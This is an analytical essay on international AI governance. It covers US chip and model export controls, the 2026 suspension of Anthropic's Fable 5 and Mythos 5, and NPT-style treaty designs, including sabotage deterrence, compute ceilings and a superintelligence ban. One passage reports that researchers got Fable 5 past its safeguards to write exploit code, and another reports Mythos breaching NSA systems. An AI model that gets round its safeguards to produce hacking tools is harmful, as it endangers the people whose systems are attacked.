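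Chinese companies felt the effects at once. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers and that Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia's newer chips. Head Topics' *US Approves Nvidia and AMD GPU Sales to Chinese Military-Linked Entities* reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target for data centres. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, had already said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

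Such statements are good evidence that the controls hurt, since a company gains little by telling investors or customers that it lacks chips. But they don't show how much more advanced Chinese models would be without the controls. Enforcement has been poor. Dodge and Hochberg, who favour stricter controls, cite a Reuters review of public tenders that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. They estimate that the Western advantage in chipmaking will remain useful for five to ten years. Alibaba and Tencent expect Chinese manufacturers to produce advanced AI chips at scale in 2027 or 2028.

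### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Three days later, a letter from Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

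The letter cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that China or Russia would use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says this fear has some basis, given the models' reported hacking skills, but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. BIS had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to annul the order.

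The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order in this case denied China only what a Chinese company already offered. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether the department had tested all the models by one standard.

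On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, which he could change at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

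Some of Anthropic's supporters could suspect retaliation, because the company had already quarrelled with the administration over military uses of its models. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. The administration says Anthropic did not take Amazon's warning seriously. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reports, which suggests that its concern went beyond the quarrel with Anthropic. However, Anthropic received an order that threatened criminal penalties rather than a request.

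### Closer to 1946 than to 1968

| Measure | Whom it restricts | Limit on its author | Treatment of allies | Did it give way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | All other countries | None | Excluded, even Britain | Yes, for Britain in 1958 |
| NPT, 1968 | States without the bomb | No transfer of weapons, and a duty to negotiate disarmament | Most had to renounce the bomb | Washington made exceptions for Israel, Pakistan and India, which never joined |
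| Chip rules, 2022–23 | China and other embargoed countries | None | Free to buy, but some gave up sales | Yes, for the H20 and H200 |
| Diffusion rule, 2025 | Most of the world | None | Eighteen partners nearly exempt, others under quotas | Yes, before it applied |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All foreigners | None intended, though Americans lost access too | Same as rivals | Yes, after 18 days |
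| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chinese-owned companies, and buyers in five more countries | None | Thailand, an ally, needs licences | Too early to tell |

The June order is the control closest to the secrecy of 1946. In both cases Washington treated friends and enemies alike and acted before it had a settled policy. But the 1946 Act protected knowledge that the government owned and few foreigners had, whereas the June order withdrew a commercial product from customers who could switch to competing products.

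Like the Act, the chip rules deny technology to others without their consent, and they share its weakness that a capable rival can build its own. But Washington also pressed West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan not to build nuclear weapons, which is among the better evidence that it feared those weapons even in friendly hands. The chip rules mostly spare allies. Nothing in them stops Britain or Japan from building a frontier model, so they look aimed at a particular rival rather than at a dangerous technology.

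The lack of American self-restraint is weaker evidence of motive than it may seem, because an export rule cannot limit what companies do at home, and a government acting alone has no assurance that its rival will match a limit. The United States could still pass a domestic law. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in an article for Persuasion that it should first prohibit superintelligence at home and then seek an international ban. Washington has adopted nothing like that, and its executive order of 2 June 2026 on frontier models relies on voluntary cooperation.

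### Beijing's response

China challenged the 2022 rules at the World Trade Organization and later restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which manufacturers of chips and other electronics need. The restrictions gave China something to trade, as the H20 deal showed. Few of the states that were asked to forgo nuclear weapons under the NPT had comparable leverage over Washington in 1968. Yet after the H20 went back on sale, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip, which also helped Chinese chipmakers.

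At a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Dodge and Hochberg regard the proposal as an attempt to set the rules, spread technology to China and its allies, and delay the leader in AI. They compare it to Atoms for Peace, whose technology and trained staff sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. Their description of the proposal assumes bad faith throughout and comes from a section that they say an AI model largely wrote.

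Even so, their point about interest is sound. They list the proposal's main elements as international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, none of which would cap China's own models. The proposal offers access to technology, as Article IV of the NPT does, but without a commitment like the one in Article II, where states renounce nuclear weapons. A country behind in chips gains from such an arrangement. But China's complaint about exclusion and the American fear of misuse can both be justified, even if the complaint benefits China and the controls preserve an American lead.

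Dodge and Hochberg do not apply that test to their own side. They want the United States to deny AI capability to China and its allies "as broadly as possible" to create "asymmetric advantage". Chinese officials who suspect that talk of AI safety hides a policy of keeping China behind can point to this as an open recommendation of that policy.

### Do AI companies seek rules to protect their lead?

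Critics make a similar charge against the leading laboratories. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee that a government agency should license the most capable models. That autumn Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation for its own benefit. Both critics had a stake in the dispute, since Meta was releasing open-weight models that licensing could have restricted, and Sacks opposed state laws that Anthropic supported.

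The charge is plausible because large companies can afford regulation more easily. Suppose a licence requires $50 million a year of testing and legal work. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but half for a newcomer with revenue of $100 million. A rule that applies only to models above a high threshold avoids much of this problem because it exempts most newcomers until they approach the frontier.

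The effect of a slowdown also depends on what stops. Suppose one company is four months ahead of another. If both stop all development for four months, the leader keeps its lead. If neither may go beyond the leader's present level, the follower can use the four months to catch up. A rule that let only companies already at the frontier continue would make their lead permanent, much as the NPT's cut-off date fixed the number of recognised nuclear powers. Observers can therefore infer little about a company's motive from its call to slow down until the company specifies the rule.

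The sacrifices companies make are better evidence of their motives. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking skills, giving up sales. Miotti reports that the head of the National Security Agency, General Joshua Rudd, confirmed that the model had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours, so the danger was not just marketing. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it deliberately set the safeguards to block many harmless requests. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which it says customers disliked.

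A company interested only in blocking competitors would not need safeguards that annoy paying users. A sceptic can fairly answer that a reputation for safety wins cautious customers, and that a company can still use a model it withholds from the public. But these points explain limited releases better than they explain such safeguards.

Anthropic gives up less by supporting chip controls than by taking some of its other positions. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic sells no chips, and stricter controls would weaken Chinese developers whose cheaper models compete with its own. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and its lobbyists argue that selling to China helps American security. Each company's view of the danger matches its business interests, which doesn't prove either view wrong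 but makes both weak evidence.

Opposition to the June controls does not clear the laboratories of the charge that they want rules only for their competitors, since a company with that aim would also have opposed them. Anthropic objected to the order, and OpenAI said that the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable. But Anthropic also proposed a more demanding law that would bind it as well as its rivals. The government could block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process, with equal rules for all frontier developers. Meanwhile, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft an industry standard for judging failed safeguards. It has invited others to join, but large companies will have written the first version.

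## What would an AI treaty offer the states asked to hold back?

American controls on chips and models restrict other countries without their agreement. A treaty would need governments to accept limits themselves, and most would be giving up the chance to build a frontier model later, since they have none now. States without the bomb were in a similar position in 1968. Those that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up the option of building one in return for civil technology, a promise of disarmament talks and some assurance that their neighbours would not build one either.

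### The proposals and their terms

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want the great powers to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare three options: an NPT-style treaty with added rules of use, verified limits on every state, and an international monopoly. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, design a worldwide system that could stop large training runs. Campaigners such as Andrea Miotti of ControlAI want to ban superintelligence altogether.

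The narrowest proposals are in *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026 by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote it. None of these designs is a draft treaty, so some entries in the table, especially those on leaving, are inferred from the designs.

| Design | Whom it binds | Do the leaders limit themselves? | What others receive | Who inspects | Who enforces | How a party could leave |
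|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial to rogue actors (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Sellers and owners of advanced chips and models | No agreed cap, but each fears sabotage | Protection from terrorists who use AI | States track chips and spy on rivals | States, through export controls and sabotage | It has no membership to give up |
| NPT with rules of use (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | Mainly states outside a small club | Only in how they use AI | Compensation, such as remote access to models | Mostly suppliers checking exports | Club members | Probably on notice, as under the NPT |
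| Verified limits (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | All states | Yes | The same limits on the leaders | Other states or an international agency | States or the agency | On notice, though others might then race |
| International monopoly (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | All states | Yes, if they hand frontier work to a shared body | A share in that body | The body | The body, by deterring new entrants | Only by starting again without its models |
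| Compute regime (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | All makers and users of advanced chips | Yes | The same ceiling for everyone | Auditors of supply chains and computing records | Licensing bodies and the chips themselves | With difficulty, if chips need licences to run |
| Ban on superintelligence | All states | Yes | The same ban on the leaders | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Proposals by Sisson and Jiang | The United States and China | Yes, in some military uses | A lower risk of war between the two | Nobody | Nobody | Either could stop complying |

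### Designs with two classes of state

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the great powers restrain one another by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that saw a rival close to building a dominant AI system could spy on the project, corrupt its training run, attack the cooling or power supply of its data centre and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, and they want to make it more stable with measures from the Cold War, such as agreeing on steps of escalation and placing data centres far from cities. They would also have the powers agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences.

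This threat protects only states that can carry it out. A country without strong cyber forces or missiles could not stop an American or Chinese project, but either power could stop that country's. The strategy therefore divides states into two classes, by military strength instead of a cut-off date. Without a treaty, the states that control the chips will also decide which small states are pariahs.

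In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks and colleagues describe the NPT as a case of powers uniting to keep fissile material from terrorists. The treaty's negotiators were mainly worried about governments, above all West Germany's. A better precedent for keeping weapons from terrorists is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in 2004 and which requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. Governments agree on that aim easily because none of them loses status by it. It is harder to decide what to offer a government that wants frontier AI for itself, and none of the strategy's three tools for non-proliferation (tracking chips, guarding models from theft and preventing misuse) gives such a government anything in exchange.

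Sabotage could also lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattack, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and these would risk nuclear escalation. Attacks can also make the danger they target harder to monitor. Governments now know less about Iran's uranium because the attacks on the country ended regular checks.

The NPT with rules of use, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call NPT+, would openly keep the NPT's two classes of states. A few powers would develop advanced AI under agreed norms, deny it to everyone else and compensate the states they denied. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this the only multilateral approach with a strong historical precedent for governing a powerful military technology. Because the leading powers could build what they like, the treaty would need little inspection of them, but it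 would also do little about accidents in their laboratories.

The compensation could include access through an API, a connection that lets customers use a model while it stays on its owner's servers. This is a weaker benefit than a reactor because access can end at short notice, as it did in June 2026 when an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. The United States could also withhold nuclear fuel, as it threatened to do to South Korea, but a country with fuel in stock had some time to respond. A treaty could guarantee access, but Article IV of the NPT also promised an exchange of technology, and the United States still decided case by case what to supply.

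The offer must also compete with models that anyone can download. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has urged countries to use open-source AI, offered to help developing countries build their capabilities and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. He does not ask these countries to give up anything in return.

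Suppose a government values remote access to the best models at 10, free open-weight models at 8 and the freedom to develop its own at 3. Suppose also that only treaty members get remote access, which makes the open-weight models redundant for them. Outside the treaty, the government has open-weight models and the freedom to develop its own, worth 11 together. Inside, it gives up that freedom and has remote access, worth 10, so it stays out. If the leading states stopped publishing models and the old ones became useless, staying out would be worth only 3, and the government would join. It would then be worse off than before the treaty, which would fit the cartel account, unless the added safety from having fewer frontier developers was worth more than 1 to it.

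### Designs with one rule for everyone

Verified limits would apply to the leading states as well. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such limits would address more risks than NPT+, but doubt that great powers would accept the inspections. Inspectors can count artillery shells without making them less useful, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once the enemy knows about it. The trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control is therefore especially severe for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that great powers have never submitted to inspections as invasive as the IAEA's. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a partial exception, but it covered weapons that both sides had agreed to destroy.

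Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect facilities. It would examine code on site and report only whether the facility complied, so no foreign inspector would see secrets. That would ease the trade-off between inspection and secrecy if both sides trusted the system, but each would have reason to distrust one the other had trained.

An international monopoly would need less intrusive inspection than limits on many separate projects. Only one body could do frontier work, so any national frontier project would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge whether it stayed within limits. The idea goes back to the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, on which Bernard Baruch based his plan. Its modern version is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Poorer states could gain a share in research they could not afford alone. But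 the United States and China would have to hand over their most valuable projects, and they would face the same quarrel that defeated Baruch, over who gives up what first. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn of a monopoly that nobody agreed to, in which one state's lead becomes permanent. They consider it too early to say which of their three agreements is most feasible.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would limit the computation available for training. They mention 10^25 operations as a possible first ceiling for a training run, which is a tenth of the threshold in the Diffusion rule. They also mention 10^20 operations a second as a possible limit for a cluster of chips. A cluster running at that speed could reach the training ceiling in about 28 hours, so limiting the size of clusters would not be enough. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing.

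The regime would rely on three kinds of control:

- limits built into the chips, including licences that a chip needs in order to run;
- a global register that follows chips from the factory to the user;
- laws on how many chips companies may make and who may buy them.

The authors accept that some of these mechanisms, particularly those built into hardware, are not ready for use.

A common limit on AI development would favour the countries that are behind, which could keep advancing until they reached it while the leaders had to stop. Unless the treaty required the leaders to delete the models they had already trained, they would still have them. Whoever issued licences under the treaty would have power over data centres everywhere. If the issuer were an American company or agency, other countries would depend on Washington even more than they do now.

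The compute ceiling would have to fall as algorithms improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a panel of experts to revise it quickly, using tests of what models trained with less computation can do. Unlike NPT members, who knew when they joined what they were renouncing, states in a compute regime would accept a limit that the panel could later tighten. They would therefore care a great deal about who chose the panel.

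States without frontier AI would give up the least under a ban on superintelligence, and if the fear behind it is justified, they would gain as much safety as anyone. An October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a ban after reading an essay by Alexandr Wang. Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in the essay that people could lose control of superintelligent systems.

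More than 70 states have joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of them has any. A ban on superintelligence that attracted only countries unable to build it would achieve as little. But nobody has superintelligence yet, so no state would have to dismantle a weapon it already relied on. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want exactly the abilities that would trigger a halt, and that without verification each side would continue in secret. This objection is strong against a voluntary pause or a declaration with no enforcement, but weaker against a ban enforced through something like the compute regime.

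### Have great powers ever given up a weapon without a substitute?

Emery-Xu and colleagues claim that there is no clear historical case of great powers holding back from a powerful weapons technology unless they had a replacement ready. If they are right, any treaty design that binds the leading states would be unprecedented.

In the best-known arms bans, the great powers agreed to give up weapons for which they had alternatives. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the convention against them in 1972, but both still had nuclear weapons. Even so, Moscow secretly ran a large biological programme. The great powers could give up chemical weapons because they had other ways to deter and fight an enemy. When the superpowers scrapped their land-based intermediate-range missiles, they kept missiles at sea and on aircraft that could reach many of the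 same targets.

Two other treaties are harder to fit to the claim. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy largely stopped building battleships for ten years and scrapped many of those they had. Naval officers generally regarded battleships as the decisive weapon at sea. The powers then competed in building cruisers, a partial substitute. The treaty allowed Japan only three-fifths of the British or American tonnage, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

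The ABM Treaty is the better counterexample. It barred both superpowers from developing as well as deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. No other weapon could shield a city from missiles, yet the treaty lasted thirty years. A defender of the claim could answer that the threat of retaliation was a substitute, because it deterred the attack that interceptors were meant to stop. The interceptors of 1972 were also unreliable, so perhaps they were not a powerful technology.

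Both answers are reasonable, but they make the claim hard to disprove. After states give up a weapon, one can nearly always find a substitute for it or decide that it was never very powerful. The claim is more useful as a reminder to ask what a state would rely on instead, as West Germany and Japan continued to rely on American protection when they renounced the bomb.

A state that renounced AI above some limit could still use everything below it, which would be enough for most purposes. But those permitted systems would not protect the state if a system above the limit could defeat them all. People who fear superintelligence expect this, so the more justified their fear is, the harder it will be to persuade a leading state to stop.

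### What two experts proposed for Washington and Beijing

Sisson and Jiang take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. If an AI system started an attack by itself, the victim might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack.

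Jiang proposes explicitly banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protecting energy, finance and health care. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a common definition of "meaningful human control", because the two governments could otherwise use the phrase for very different levels of autonomy.

Jiang's hotline is meant for exchanges that move too fast for people to intervene, so an unanswered or delayed call would defeat its purpose. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. She explains that lower-ranking officers wait for the leadership to settle on a response, which can take days.

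These proposals treat the two countries as equals and ask neither to slow its research. They include no inspections, and neither government has publicly endorsed them. Other countries would benefit if the two powers avoided an accidental war. But Sisson's rule covers only attacks on the other power, so it would not stop either government from letting an AI system attack a third country's electricity grid.

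### The official dialogue since September 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, lead the current talks and also conduct the trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their first exchange on AI, in September 2026, was part of consultations on trade. Combining the two makes it easier to trade AI safety against tariffs or chips, as Washington did when it linked sales of the H20 chip to rare earths.

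After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would convene by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The leaders also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing approves of the dialogue.

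On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) also quotes his warning that their interests "will not always coincide". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not say who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert.

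Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA did not find the agreement in any of the written statements from the meeting. In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two sides scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

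### Joint restraint, joint denial or neither?

The superpowers also began with modest steps. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents that might look like an attack. The AI warning channel resembles the 1971 agreement. Such measures can get both sides used to cooperating, but they do not require either side to limit anything.

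The Center for American Progress, an American think tank close to the Democrats, hoped the new dialogue would lead to joint restraint. It wanted the two governments to define what kind of threat should make them slow frontier development. It also proposed an emergency phone line and a working group on how each side uses testing and restrictions to slow development. The governments have agreed on a warning channel and expect to discuss testing, but they have announced nothing about slowing down. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

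Other advisers think ambitious goals would do harm. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of good technical practice, without negotiation, between delegations of senior officials and technical experts. It would exclude export controls and open-source policy. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* likewise suggests starting with one or two manageable subjects. A narrow agenda would make early results more likely, but chips and open models are the main ways other countries obtain AI, so the US and China could not agree on joint restraint or joint denial in a dialogue that excluded both.

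The United States and China look even less likely to join in denying AI to other states than to restrain themselves. Joint denial would require China to stop publishing strong models, which Xi is offering to developing countries. Washington's main target is China, and the American rule limiting Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany. Neither Washington nor Beijing has named a third country whose AI it fears as much as the other's.

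The two governments share an interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to make weapons, and MacCarthy and Schonander list weapons-related misuse as a subject worth discussing. A common standard for testing models against such misuse would be a limited form of denial, aimed at terrorist groups instead of states. But it would have little effect on open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

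If China and the United States did agree on something larger, they could invite others to join. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Tsinghua University scholar Sun Chenghao proposes this for human control of nuclear weapons, with Britain, France and Russia adopting the principle and support at the UN. States without nuclear weapons would have little reason to object, since the rule would restrain only the powers that have them.

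### What it would cost to leave most states out

Two governments can negotiate faster than 190. In discussing national standards, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that rules among a few countries can lead to a wider system, but that states without advanced AI may be left out of crucial decisions while that system takes shape.

Leaving out the states asked to hold back would weaken verification, because companies make and use advanced chips in many countries. A global register would need all these countries to report what they make, sell and use. An agreement between the United States and China would not give inspectors the right to enter a data centre in Malaysia. If it limited training only in those two countries, a company could move its training abroad.

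It would also reduce the treaty's legitimacy, which would weaken verification. Resentment of the nuclear powers helped to stop the Additional Protocol from becoming universal. A government that sees AI controls as a cartel has less reason to pursue smugglers or report a suspicious data centre. It can also turn to suppliers outside the agreement.

The consent of other countries would matter less if the United States and China limited only themselves, because other countries would gain some safety and give up little. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, and inspections in those two countries would for now cover most of the largest training runs. If the two powers instead tried to deny AI to other countries, they would need far more help, because those countries would have to agree to give up AI development and police their own companies.

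Wide membership also has drawbacks, as the failed NPT review of 2026 showed. In the original NPT talks, the superpowers wrote the first draft, and other governments then won a fixed term for the treaty and regular reviews. An AI treaty could offer states the same chance to reconsider, but with a much shorter term because the technology changes so fast.
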